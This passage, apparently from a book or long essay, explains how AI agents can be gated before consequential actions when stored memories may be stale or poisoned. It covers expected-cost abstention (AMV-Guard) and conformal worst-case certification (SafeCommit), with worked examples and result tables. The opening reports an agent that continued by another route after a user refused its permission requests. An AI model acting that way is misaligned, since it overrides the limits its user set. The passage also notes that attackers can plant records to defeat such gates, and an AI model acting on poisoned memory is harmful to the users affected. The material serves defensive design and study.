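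The agent also has to follow the user's answer in its later actions. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route, and they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Similarly, if a user rejects an old address and the gate cancels only that booking, the agent might try a second courier with the same address. To prevent this, the gate has to apply the refusal to the record, and to every action that depends on it, until the user supplies a new address.

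## Setting the decision by what a mistake would cost

A developer can calculate a gate's thresholds from the harm a mistake would do, instead of choosing them by hand as in MAP-Graph. Wang and colleagues, who devised the example of one address and two parcels, published a method for this in October 2026. They call the problem action-conditioned memory verification. After the agent proposes an action, the gate must decide which of the records behind it to check, and then whether to proceed or abstain.

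### Which records deserve a check

Suppose an agent is about to send a valuable parcel and retrieves three records about the user: they find this courier's drivers friendly, they prefer morning deliveries, and they live at X. Wang and colleagues call a record *relevant* if it is related in meaning to the task, and all three are. A record is *action-supporting* if one of the action's premises rests on it. The delivery preference and the address are action-supporting because the booking includes a time slot and an address, but the opinion of the drivers is not. A record is *critical* if replacing its stored value with the true one would materially change the loss from carrying out the action. Only the address is critical, because a wrong time slot would be a nuisance but a wrong address could lose the parcel.

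The same address would not be critical for a parcel of advertising leaflets. The gate should spend its checks on critical records.

By these definitions, every critical record is also relevant, though similarity search can still miss it, as with the nut allergy and the satay.

### The cost of declining

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to decide comes from early work on reading printed characters. Chow (1957) designed a recognition system that minimised expected risk, using weights set in advance for the consequences of its decisions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting a character and how errors trade off against rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from deciding is greater than the loss from abstaining.

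For a stored address, let $p$ be the probability that it is wrong, $\theta$ the cost of sending the parcel to a wrong address, and $\kappa$ the cost of not sending it. The agent should abstain if

$$p\,\theta > \kappa$$

Suppose the address has a 20% chance of being wrong. The agent should send the parcel if a mistake would cost less than five times as much as not sending it. The rule never recommends abstaining when a mistake costs less than abstaining, which is why *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) requires the cost of abstaining to lie between the cost of a right answer and the cost of a wrong one.

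The same rule can be used to judge a fixed threshold. If MAP-Graph's trust scores were true probabilities, its threshold of 0.85 for high-risk actions would suit mistakes up to about 6.7 times as harmful as declining. That ratio seems low for a large bank transfer.

### Adding the option to check

An agent can often get more evidence before it decides. According to *The Value of Information in War*, Ronald Howard of Stanford worked out in 1966 that such evidence is worth the expected gain from the better decisions it makes possible.

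Suppose the agent can check the address for 0.05, and that the check gives the right result 90% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. Out of 1,000 such parcels, the results would be:

| Result of the check | Address right | Address wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the address | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Contradicts the address | 80 | 180 | 260 |

A confirmed address is wrong in 20 cases out of 740, or 2.7%. A contradicted one is wrong in 180 out of 260, or 69%. In general, for a check that is right with probability $r$, the chance of error after a confirmation ($p^+$) or a contradiction ($p^-$) is

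$$p^{+} = \frac{p(1-r)}{(1-p)r + p(1-r)}, \qquad p^{-} = \frac{pr}{(1-p)(1-r) + pr}$$

Suppose the agent sends the parcel after a confirmation and abstains after a contradiction. It always pays 0.05 for the check. It abstains 26% of the time, at a cost of 1, and 2% of the time it sends the parcel to a wrong address that the check confirmed. The expected cost is

$$0.05 + 0.26 \times 1 + 0.02\,\theta = 0.31 + 0.02\,\theta$$

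Sending without a check has an expected cost of $0.2\,\theta$, which is lower than the cost of checking when $\theta$ is below 0.31/0.18, or about 1.72. Abstaining without a check costs 1, which is lower than the cost of checking when $\theta$ is above 0.69/0.02, or 34.5. The agent should therefore send the parcel without checking if a mistake would cost less than 1.72, check the address if it would cost between 1.72 and 34.5, and abstain without checking if it would cost more.

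The next table gives the expected costs for three parcels. "Check first" assumes that the agent makes the cheaper choice after seeing the result.

| Cost of a mistake | Send unchecked | Check first | Abstain unchecked | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | Send |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | Check |
| 100 | 20.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Abstain |

If a mistake means a loss of 1, the agent should send the parcel even after a contradiction, because a 69% chance of losing 1 is better than a certain loss of 1. The check would not change the decision and would add 0.05 to the loss. If a mistake means a loss of 10, the expected loss from sending falls to 0.27 after a confirmation and rises to 6.92 after a contradiction. The agent should then send only after a confirmation, so it gains by checking.

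If a mistake costs 100, sending the parcel to even a confirmed address carries an expected loss of 2.70, more than the cost of abstaining. No result from the check could justify sending the parcel, so paying for the check is a waste. If a mistake costs between 34.5 and 37, a confirmation would justify sending the parcel, but the expected saving is less than the price of the check.

So the case for checking grows with the harm a mistake could do, but disappears for the most dangerous actions because the agent doesn't carry them out. Wang and colleagues conclude that a gate must be able to abstain immediately, not only after using up its checks.

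The upper limit exists because the check is unreliable. A perfect check would have an expected cost of 0.25, made up of 0.05 for the check itself and 0.20 for the 20% chance of having to abstain. That total would stay the same however much a mistake would cost, so the agent should then check even the most valuable parcel.

### When one check is worthless and two are not

A check doesn't change the average risk of the proposed action. For the parcel with a cost of 10, the expected loss from sending is 2.00 before the check. Afterwards, it is 0.27 with probability 0.74 and 6.92 with probability 0.26, which averages 2.00 again. An agent that would send the parcel whatever the result gains nothing from the check. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for any action fixed in advance, so a gate that scored checks by how much they reduce the risk of the proposed action would never run one that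 cost anything.

The gain comes from the 26% of cases in which the agent changes its decision. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022) gives the general theorem that, when an observation takes no resources to obtain, waiting for it is strictly better if its outcome might change the final decision. If the observation does take resources, the expected improvement must also outweigh them. A gate that simply checks the record with the lowest trust score may check records whose truth makes no difference to what the agent does.

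Evaluating checks one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose the agent has a second check for the parcel where a mistake costs 100, equally reliable and with independent errors. The agent runs it only if the first check confirms the address. If both confirm it, the chance that the address is wrong falls to about 0.3% and the expected loss from sending to 0.31, so the agent can send the parcel. The expected cost of this plan is 0.64, including the checks, the abstentions and the remaining mistakes. Abstaining costs 1, and using either check alone would cost more than that.

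This works only if the errors really are independent. Two lookups in the same outdated customer database would usually give the same wrong answer.

### Other ways to choose a check

Researchers had proposed simpler ways to spend a limited number of checks. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built EnvProbe for agents that keep a table of beliefs about their surroundings. At each step it gives every belief a priority:

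$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} + \text{dependency} + \text{staleness} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Criticality is how important the belief is to completing the task, and dependency is how much the next action relies on it. Staleness grows with the time since the last check, and uncertainty is 1 minus the model's stated confidence. If the belief with the highest priority reaches a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent looks up that belief and plans again.

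On tasks with chains of dependent tools, the agent ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. Removing the model's stated uncertainty from the score raised the share of correct beliefs to 48.8%, which suggests the model was often confident about the wrong things. But task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai explain that each check uses one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent can end with more correct beliefs but complete fewer tasks. They tested only GPT-4o mini, in environments they had built.

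EnvProbe has no option to abstain, and its criticality score measures importance to the task, not the harm a mistake would cause. An address is equally necessary for delivering leaflets and jewellery, but a wrong address would usually do more harm when delivering jewellery.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, let the language model decide but give it the relevant probabilities and costs. They first tested this on a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can open boxes before guessing, but each one it opens shrinks the prize by a known factor. If opening a box leaves 80% of the prize, the best policy is to guess as soon as one box is more than 80% likely to hold it, and otherwise to open the likeliest box. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 23% of 100 puzzles without the probabilities and in 94% with them. With step-by-step reasoning switched off,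 it followed the policy in only 20%, even with the probabilities.

The model could therefore do this kind of reasoning when given the right numbers. The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks, where the researchers had to estimate the probabilities. In one task, the model chose between answering a factual question from its own knowledge and searching first. The researchers used past results to correct the model's stated confidence, which cut the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The average reward, which counts correct answers and subtracts a penalty for searching, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

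In all of these tasks, a wrong answer scores zero, the lowest possible score. That scoring suits quiz questions, but an agent that sends money to the wrong account does more harm than one that fails to send it.

### How AMV-Guard makes the decision

AMV-Guard, a program by Wang and colleagues, applies the calculation to an agent's actions. It first looks for premises in two ways. A language model reads the proposed action, the plan and the retrieved records, and suggests what has to be true. Separately, fixed rules based on each tool's published interface add its required inputs and known conditions. To send a text message, for example, the agent needs the right phone number and a working cellular connection. The program discards a model suggestion unless it refers to a stored record, an available check or the target of the action.

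Next, AMV-Guard uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that each supporting record is wrong. The model's inputs are the record's age, its source's trust score, how many records support or contradict it, how many later premises depend on it, and the confidence attached to it. AMV-Guard then converts this estimate into the probability that the premise is false. For example, if an action requires Wi-Fi to be on, and a record with a 10% chance of error says that it is off, the premise has a 90% chance of being false.

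The program then calculates the value of each check within its budget, runs the one with the largest positive value, updates its probabilities and starts again. If no single check has a positive value, it looks for one that would be worth running if another could follow. Looking ahead matters a great deal when an action has several doubtful premises, since confirming the phone number doesn't help much while the connection is still in doubt. On the development data, looking two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions the gate allowed from 17.0% to 100%, without letting through any harmful ones. The average cost of checking rose from 0.059 to 1.213.

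When no further check is worthwhile, the gate allows the action or abstains. It also abstains if a required premise is unknown and cannot be checked, or if the available checks contradict each other and nothing resolves it. If a required premise is at least 95% likely to be false given the evidence, the gate returns that evidence to the agent, which can propose another action or conclude that the task is already done.

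Two safety limits make the gate stricter than the calculation for the parcels. In the main tests, the gate allowed an action only if the expected loss was at most 0.5 and the chance of losing more than 0.5 was at most 5%. Under those limits, the agent could send a parcel to the doubtful address unchecked only if the loss from a mistake was at most 0.5, instead of 1.72. A single confirmation would be enough only for losses up to 18.5, instead of 34.5. The agent would therefore have to check the address for the parcel with a potential loss of 1, although it could send that parcel unchecked under the calculation alone.

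### Results in ToolSandbox

ToolSandbox is a simulated environment in which an agent sends messages and changes settings such as Wi-Fi. Wang and colleagues let an agent build up memories from what it saw or was told, then applied one of ten conditions without telling the agent. In some conditions, they changed nothing or only a fact that didn't matter. In others, they changed a critical fact, made the checks noisy or contradictory, or gave a source a misleading trust score. They recorded the first consequential action the agent proposed and gave that same action to each gate.

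The main test ran 640 cases three times each. AMV-Guard's closest competitor is a static version with the same premises, probabilities and checks, but it doesn't revise its choice of checks after getting a result. Wang and colleagues also adapted EnvProbe and Calibrate-Then-Act to this environment. In the table, "harmful" is the share of cases in which the gate allowed a harmful action, and "coverage" is the share in which it allowed any action, including after the agent had changed its plan.

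| Method | Harmful | Cost of checks | Coverage | Task success | Harm end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0.000 | 100.00% | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Verify everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| EnvProbe, adapted | 49.00% | 2.018 | 87.00% | 74.48% | 52.19% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act, adapted | 63.61% | 0.123 | 96.89% | 67.71% | 65.89% |
| Static version | 0.00% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% | 6.82% |
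| AMV-Guard | 0.00% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.03% |

AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions, and its checks cost 33.9% less than the static version's. Its coverage was limited to 44.17% of cases largely because two thirds of the original actions were harmful. The gate allowed all of the safe third, and the other 11 percentage points of coverage came from actions that the agent proposed after changing its plan. The agent finished without needing to act in 31.83% of cases, and the gate abstained in the remaining 24.00%.

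The zero covers only harm that the gate could have prevented by checking premises. In 6.25% of the cases, the agent's first proposal was the wrong action or misread the request. Confirming that a phone number is right, for example, doesn't help if the user never wanted to send the message. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out of the gate's own figures but include them in the 7.03% of cases that ended in harm.

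The better methods differ little in task success. EnvProbe completed slightly more tasks than AMV-Guard but allowed harm in about half the cases, so a developer who measured only success would miss the difference in harm. The results for EnvProbe and Calibrate-Then-Act call for some caution because a competitor adapted both methods to a problem neither was designed for.

Most of the safety comes from the premises, the probabilities and the safety limits, which the static version also has. Choosing again after each result mainly reduces checking. It also did so with two other models, by 42.3% with Qwen3.5-27B and 58.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With DeepSeek, however, task success fell from 74.79% to 70.16% and end-to-end harm rose from 14.27% to 15.78%.

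### Why verifying everything still failed

The policy that verifies everything let through harmful actions in 23.67% of cases, even though it used more budget on checks than AMV-Guard. Despite its name, it can leave some checks undone, because it has a budget of 4 units for the whole task. It runs the available check that needs the fewest units first and continues until no remaining check fits the budget. In some cases, a 1-unit check was right only 70% of the time, while a reliable check needed 3 units, so the policy can have too little budget left for the reliable checks.

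When it has no checks left to run, the policy abstains if a premise is unknown or no check covers it. Otherwise it goes ahead without calculating the remaining risk. Suppose a check that is right 70% of the time confirms the address from the earlier example. The chance of error falls from 20% to just under 10%. If a mistake were costly, that would exceed AMV-Guard's 5% limit, but the policy still sends the parcel because it has verified the address.

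### How good the probabilities have to be

Chow's rule assumes the agent knows the exact chance of a mistake. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns against using it with estimated scores for the same reason.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a program should decide whenever it is more than 80% sure, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A memory gate's task is harder because its threshold changes with the action. The agent should send the parcel without a check if the chance of error is below 10% when a mistake would cost 10, but below 1% when it would cost 100. The estimate for the same record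 has to be accurate enough for both thresholds.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of calibration by using first the records' raw confidence scores, then scores calibrated on increasing amounts of training data. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often records were wrong. These figures cover only the gate's first decision on each action.

| Source of the probabilities | Calibration error | Harmful | Safe actions allowed | Cost of checks |
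|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.319 | 65.83% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 10% of the training data | 0.114 | 3.40% | 86% | 0.980 |
| 25% | 0.123 | 0.00% | 86% | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.108 | 0.00% | 100% | 1.082 |
| All of it | 0.082 | 0.00% | 100% | 1.167 |

Raw confidence scores were so high that the gate never ran a check and let nearly everything through. Even a little training data removed most of the harm. But the best scores were still wrong by 8 percentage points on average, which is more than the gate's 5% limit on the chance of serious loss. They seem to have been accurate enough to trigger a check, and the result of the check then determined the gate's decision. Where no good check exists, an error of that size could matter much more.

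The calibration depends on examples where each record is known to be right or wrong. The simulator supplied those answers here, but a company would have to collect them. Rates learned from one group of users might not fit another.

### The weaker result in AppWorld

Wang and colleagues also tried the method in AppWorld, the benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, but transferred only the rules for choosing checks and stopping. Each action had one combined premise and one combined check, so the test did not measure how well the method finds premises or chooses among several checks. They ran each of the 100 tasks with accurate memories and with stale ones.

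| Method | Harmful | Safe actions allowed | Cost of checks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 18.95% | 100.00% | 0.000 | 35.50% |
| Verify everything | 6.32% | 54.74% | 5.600 | 11.00% |
| Static version | 8.42% | 72.63% | 2.655 | 30.50% |
| AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 70.53% | 2.090 | 28.00% |

AMV-Guard's checks used 21.3% fewer resources than the static version's, but it completed fewer tasks. The two had effectively the same number of harmful cases, 15 and 16 out of 190. Compared with having no gate, AMV-Guard prevented 21 harmful actions and completed 15 fewer tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful actions would have done. Verifying everything was slightly safer, but the agent finished only one task in nine.

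### Premises that nobody lists

A gate of this kind can check only the premises it has found. If neither the language model nor the rules flag that a phone number might have changed, AMV-Guard assigns no probability or loss to that possibility and in effect treats the number as certainly right. Better calibration and more checks can't make up for a premise that was never found.

Wang and colleagues measured this with 160 proposed actions in each of four settings:

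| Setting | Critical premises found | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| New kinds of tool | 95.91% | 8.23% |
| New subject areas | 92.45% | 15.19% |
| Requests in unstructured language | 94.97% | 10.13% |

In new subject areas, the program missed about one critical premise in 13, and the gate allowed harmful actions in about one case in seven. So few omissions can do this much damage because most actions have only a few critical premises, and a single false one can be enough to cause harm. The gate allowed every safe action in all four settings, so a developer would see no sign in its ordinary behaviour that the program was missing premises.

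The rules found all the critical premises for familiar tools but only 12.58% of them for new kinds of tool, where the gate depended almost entirely on the language model. A developer can reduce this dependence by writing rules for each tool that can do serious damage. This is manageable for an agent with ten tools, but a lot of work for one that can use any website.

### Who sets the costs

The calculation also requires a numerical estimate of the harm. In ToolSandbox, Wang and colleagues sorted failures into a failed task, a wrong recipient, a policy violation and anything else, and estimated weights for the first three from training data. They acknowledge that without such data, someone has to choose the weights by hand. Their simulators also leave out damage to a person's reputation, harm to third parties and delayed effects.

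The values chosen for the loss and its limit can matter more than the method. In one test, Wang and colleagues changed only the size of the loss, keeping the same actions and memories. At the highest loss level, AMV-Guard ran checks in 62.8% of cases and allowed no harmful actions. At the middle level, it ran checks in 15.8% of cases and allowed harmful actions in 64.2%, the same rate as a version that ignored the size of the loss. In the main ToolSandbox test, raising the limit on expected loss from 0.5 to 1 gave the same results as having no gate.

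The cost of abstaining also affects the decision. Suppose a shop dislikes delays and sets that cost at 10 instead of 1 for the doubtful address. The agent then checks only when a mistake would cost more than about 14.7, so a parcel with a cost of 10 goes out unchecked. The shop may also count only the refund it would pay, and not what the customer loses when a passport goes to a stranger. Wang and colleagues recommend documenting and auditing losses set by hand, because a wrong weight changes when the agent acts or declines without anyone noticing. The customer, who bears much of the loss, normally couldn't see that weight.

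## Requiring an action to be safe in every plausible situation

A gate that compares expected harms needs a number for how bad each kind of harm would be, and people may get those numbers wrong. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a program of the same name that doesn't need them. The program lists the situations consistent with the agent's evidence and lets the agent act only if the action would be safe in all of them. Someone still has to define which actions are unsafe in which situations.

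For a proposed action $a$, the test is whether this set is empty:

$$U(a) = \{\omega \in W : a \notin \Gamma(\omega)\}$$

Here $W$ is the list of plausible situations, $\omega$ is one of them, and $\Gamma(\omega)$ is the set of actions that would be safe in it. $U(a)$ contains the plausible situations in which action $a$ would not be safe. If there are none, SafeCommit certifies the action and the agent can *commit* (carry it out). The rule applies only to actions with side effects, such as deleting or sending something.

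### A temporary folder and a stored recipient

In Akewar and Ranjan's example, an agent has to delete some temporary files and send a completion note. It remembers that the folder `/work/run/latest` is disposable and that `ops@example.org` is the approved recipient. A directory listing shows recent files, but not whether the path has become a symbolic link (a pointer to a different location). The recipient record has no recent provenance. Three situations remain plausible. In the table, the folder is assumed to be still temporary in the third.

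| Situation | Delete the files | Send the note |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The folder is temporary and the recipient is right | Safe | Safe |
| 2. The folder now holds shared results | Unsafe | Safe |
| 3. The recipient record is outdated or planted | Safe | Unsafe |

Situation 2 blocks the deletion and situation 3 blocks the note. The agent can now run *probes*, which are checks with few or no side effects. For example, it can check who owns the folder and whether the path is a link. If the folder is an ordinary temporary one, the agent can rule out situation 2 and delete the files. If the folder holds shared results, the agent has to leave the files alone or propose something milder, such as moving them somewhere it can restore them from.

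The other probe is to look up the recipient in a directory. If the address is still valid, that rules out situation 3 and the agent can send the note. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not settle either question.

SafeCommit has three fallbacks for when the probes are inconclusive. It defers if the missing evidence may arrive later, for instance when the directory is offline for an hour. It escalates if the agent needs someone's approval, as when the address exists but nobody has approved sending these results to it. It abstains if no acceptable action seems possible. Escalating corresponds to the "ask" band and abstaining to "block", and SafeCommit has no equivalent of "warn". Deferring also blocks the action, but the block can end without anyone answering a question.

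### Choosing the probe that unblocks an action

SafeCommit scores each probe $p$ by how much it should shrink the set of situations blocking an action:

$$\Phi(p) = \frac{\max_a \Delta(a,p)}{c(p)+\epsilon}$$

$\Delta(a,p)$ is the expected reduction in the total weight of the situations that block action $a$, $c(p)$ is the cost of probe $p$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose the three situations have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The folder check has a 70% chance of finding a temporary folder, which would remove the 0.3 that blocks deletion, so its expected reduction is 0.21. The recipient lookup has an 80% chance of removing the 0.2 that blocks the note, so its expected reduction is 0.16. If $c(p)$ is the same for both probes, the agent checks the folder first. If $c(p)$ is twice as large for the folder check, the agent looks up the recipient first.

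The weights affect only the choice of probe. If an action is unsafe in a plausible situation, that situation blocks it whether its weight is 0.01 or 0.5.

SafeCommit also gives a probe credit for removing one of several obstacles, even if the action stays blocked. AMV-Guard, the expected-cost gate, has to look two checks ahead to account for the value of such a probe. But SafeCommit may use probes on an action it will never certify. It stops probing when the best score falls below a set level or the budget runs out.

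### How conformal calibration sets the list

If the list included every conceivable situation, SafeCommit would never certify anything, so it first removes situations that contradict hard evidence, such as those with impossible timestamps. It then gives each remaining situation a *nonconformity score*, which is higher when the situation fits the evidence less well. The score can add up penalties for old or poorly sourced records, contradictions, disagreement with tools and conflicts with policy. SafeCommit drops every situation that scores above a cut-off.

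The cut-off comes from split-conformal prediction, a general statistical method that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out step by step. It requires a set of calibration cases in which somebody knows the true situation. The developer calculates the score of the true situation in each case, sorts these scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

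$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of dropping the truth, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 2,000 cases and a target of 5%, 2,001 × 0.95 is 1,900.95, so the cut-off is the 1,901st smallest score.

This works if the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. The true situation's score in the new case is then equally likely to take any of the 2,001 positions among the old scores. It falls at or below the cut-off if it takes one of the first 1,901, so the true situation stays on the list with a probability of at least 1,901/2,001, or just over 95%.

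The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the lists become less useful. If the scores were random, false situations would stay on the lists about as often as true ones and would block most actions.

The method also needs at least 19 cases for a 5% target and at least 99 for a 1% target. With ten cases and a 5% target, the formula gives the 11th smallest score, which does not exist. SafeCommit uses the largest score instead, which lowers the guaranteed coverage to 10/11, or about 91%. Enough cases may be hard to find for the rare, dangerous actions that most need a strict limit.

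### The bound, and situations that nobody listed

Suppose SafeCommit certifies an action. The action is then safe in every situation on the list, so if the true situation is on the list, the action is safe in reality. An unsafe commit is possible only when the truth is missing. In symbols, with $\omega^*$ as the true situation:

$$P(\text{unsafe commit}) \le P(\omega^* \notin W) \le \alpha$$

With a 5% target, no more than 5% of episodes should end in an unsafe commit.

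Calibration can only keep or drop situations that something has already proposed. If the true situation never occurs to the language model or the rules that draw up the candidates, no cut-off can bring it back. Akewar and Ranjan call the probability of this $\beta$ and add it to the bound:

$$P(\text{unsafe commit}) \le \beta + (1-\beta)\alpha$$

If the proposal step misses the truth 3% of the time and calibration drops it in 5% of the remaining cases, the limit is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.85%.

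The folder example has a gap of this kind because none of its three situations combines a repurposed folder with a wrong recipient. If both were true, the folder check would find shared results, which would rule out situations 1 and 3. That would leave only situation 2, where sending the note is safe, so SafeCommit would let the agent send it without looking up the recipient.

Listing every combination of doubtful facts would fix this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. SafeCommit shortens the list by merging situations in which the same actions are safe. Merging can't change the result, because the test only considers which actions are safe in each situation. With two actions, there are at most four groups, however many facts are in doubt.

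Akewar and Ranjan measured the effect of omissions in a simulation with a 5% calibration target:

| True situation left out | Unsafe commits | Limit (α + β) | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 0.0% |

The last column shows a worrying result: leaving out the true situation didn't cause the gate to withhold action, because a wrong action could be safe in every remaining situation. Missed premises have much the same effect on AMV-Guard.

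An earlier worst-case proposal has the same weakness. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers competing theories that all fit the data, one of which is true. It bounds the risk of harm by using the theory that predicts the most harm, after adjusting for how plausible each theory is. The bound is guaranteed only if the true theory was among those considered and had a nonzero probability from the start.

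### Results by type of memory fault

The simulation used invented episodes with three to six situations, three possible actions and probes that always gave the right answer. For each of ten random seeds, Akewar and Ranjan set the cut-off with 2,000 episodes and tested the methods on 4,000 others. SafeCommit could use up to two probes per episode.

| Method | Unsafe commits | Tasks completed | Fell back | Probes per episode |
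|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-scoring situation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Fall back when scores are close | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0.00 |
| Check one situation at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0.00 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

SafeCommit cut unsafe commits from 41.2% to 2.6%, but a single random check cut them to 4.8%, so any method with access to a perfect probe can get most of the improvement. The results by type of fault show where SafeCommit's rule helps beyond that. The figures are the percentages of episodes that ended in an unsafe commit.

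| Memory fault | Best-scoring situation | Random check | SafeCommit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 24.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Conflicting | 25.5% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Poisoned | 62.5% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Changed permissions | 51.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Most of SafeCommit's advantage over the random check comes from cases with conflicting records, where the random check may investigate a situation unrelated to the disagreement. Poisoned records and changed permissions were the hardest cases for SafeCommit because false situations often scored better than the true one.

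In this simulation, lowering the target from 5% to 1% reduced unsafe commits to 0.6% and raised the average number of probes only from 0.55 to 0.68. The added delay would be greater where a probe means waiting for a colleague to reply. With two probes available, SafeCommit almost never had to fall back, so the results provide little evidence of how well it chooses between deferring, escalating and abstaining.

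### What the 5% is a percentage of

The bound limits unsafe commits as a share of all episodes, including those in which the agent did nothing. Without probes, SafeCommit committed in 47.2% of episodes and committed unsafely in 2.5%. This met the 5% bound, although about 5.3% of its commits were unsafe. A gate that acted in only one episode out of 20 could be wrong every time and still meet the bound.

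Knowing how often the agent's actions are wrong requires a limit on the error rate among the actions it takes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to provide such a limit for language models' answers.

The bound is also an average over different kinds of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the individual fields of tool calls, such as an email's recipient and text. Destination fields, which set where an action goes, made up about 12% of all fields in its tests. A 1% limit on errors across all fields could therefore allow errors in about 8% of destination fields. On one benchmark, a gate with a 10% overall limit had an error rate of 2.9% but let through every destination field that an attacker had altered.

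Their solution is to calibrate each kind of field separately, which requires enough examples of each. For passwords and other credentials, they had at most 22 calibration examples per split, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 1% limit. Akewar and Ranjan also recommend calibrating separately by type and severity of action, so that a cut-off learned from reversible file edits isn't applied to payments.

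### Probing, repetition and attackers

Akewar and Ranjan present their simulation as a check of the mechanism. The main experiment always included the true situation among the candidates and used no deployed agent. The simulator also supplied the scores and the exact definition of a safe action. A real developer would have to produce both from messy records.

The proof also requires the list to have 95% coverage at the moment SafeCommit stops. The program rebuilds the list after each probe and stops as soon as an action passes, so it has several chances to certify an action by mistake. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) that calibrating each turn separately gives no overall guarantee, so they divide the permitted error among the turns. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) likewise states that its guarantee for debates between models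 covers rounds fixed in advance but not stopping at the first clear answer.

If SafeCommit builds three lists in an episode, each with a 5% chance of omitting the true situation, the chance that at least one omits it could be as high as 15%. The simulation avoided this problem because its probes were perfect and could never remove the true situation. A real ownership check might wrongly report that the folder is temporary. SafeCommit would then remove situation 2 from its list, and the agent would delete the shared results with a certificate.

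Long tasks raise the risk. An agent that makes 20 commits, each with a 5% limit on the chance of being unsafe, could make one unsafe commit per task on average. Dividing a 5% limit among all 20 leaves 0.25% for each. That lower limit requires at least 399 calibration cases and makes the lists of plausible situations longer. Each commit also changes what the agent faces next, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods don't directly cover sequences that depend on their own history.

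An attacker can break exchangeability after calibration by choosing records that make the true situation look implausible. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) showed that manipulating the context can weaken a conformal guarantee, with coverage falling from 90% to 74% when language models saw other agents unanimously give a wrong answer. SafeCommit's 3.9% for poisoned records doesn't measure this risk, because the simulated attacks didn't adapt to the cut-off.

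### When the two rules disagree

In the earlier example, the stored address has a 20% chance of being wrong, and declining to send the parcel costs 1. Suppose a mistake would also cost only 1 and no check is available. The expected-cost rule sends the parcel because the expected cost of sending it is 0.20. SafeCommit declines if "the user has moved" is on its list and a lost parcel counts as unsafe, so it accepts a cost of 1 to avoid an expected cost of 0.20.

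The expected-cost rule can also be the more cautious of the two. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the folder holds the only copy of some shared results. Deleting it would then mean a loss of 1,000, while leaving the files in place means a loss of 1. The expected loss from deleting the files is 10, so the expected-cost rule keeps them. SafeCommit with a 5% target may have dropped such an unlikely situation from its list, in which case it would delete the files.

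| Case | Expected loss from acting | Cost of declining | Expected-cost rule | SafeCommit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap parcel, 20% chance of a wrong address | 0.20 | 1 | Send | Decline |
| Folder, 1% chance of destroying the only copy | 10 | 1 | Decline | Delete, if the situation is off the list |

The worst-case rule isn't always the more cautious one, because every situation listed as plausible counts as equally serious, and unlisted situations don't count at all, however much harm they would cause.

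*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) shows that the two rules suit different aims. An agent that wants the best average result needs the probability of each situation. An agent that wants the best result it can guarantee with, say, 95% probability can do equally well with a list of situations and a worst-case rule. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proved a similar result for lists whose coverage holds only on average. By design, the second agent ignores how bad the other 5% of outcomes are, which is why it can delete the folder.

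Simeone's result requires a list chosen by considering the consequences of each action. SafeCommit chooses its list based only on fit with the evidence, so it may decline more often than necessary, even for the second agent.

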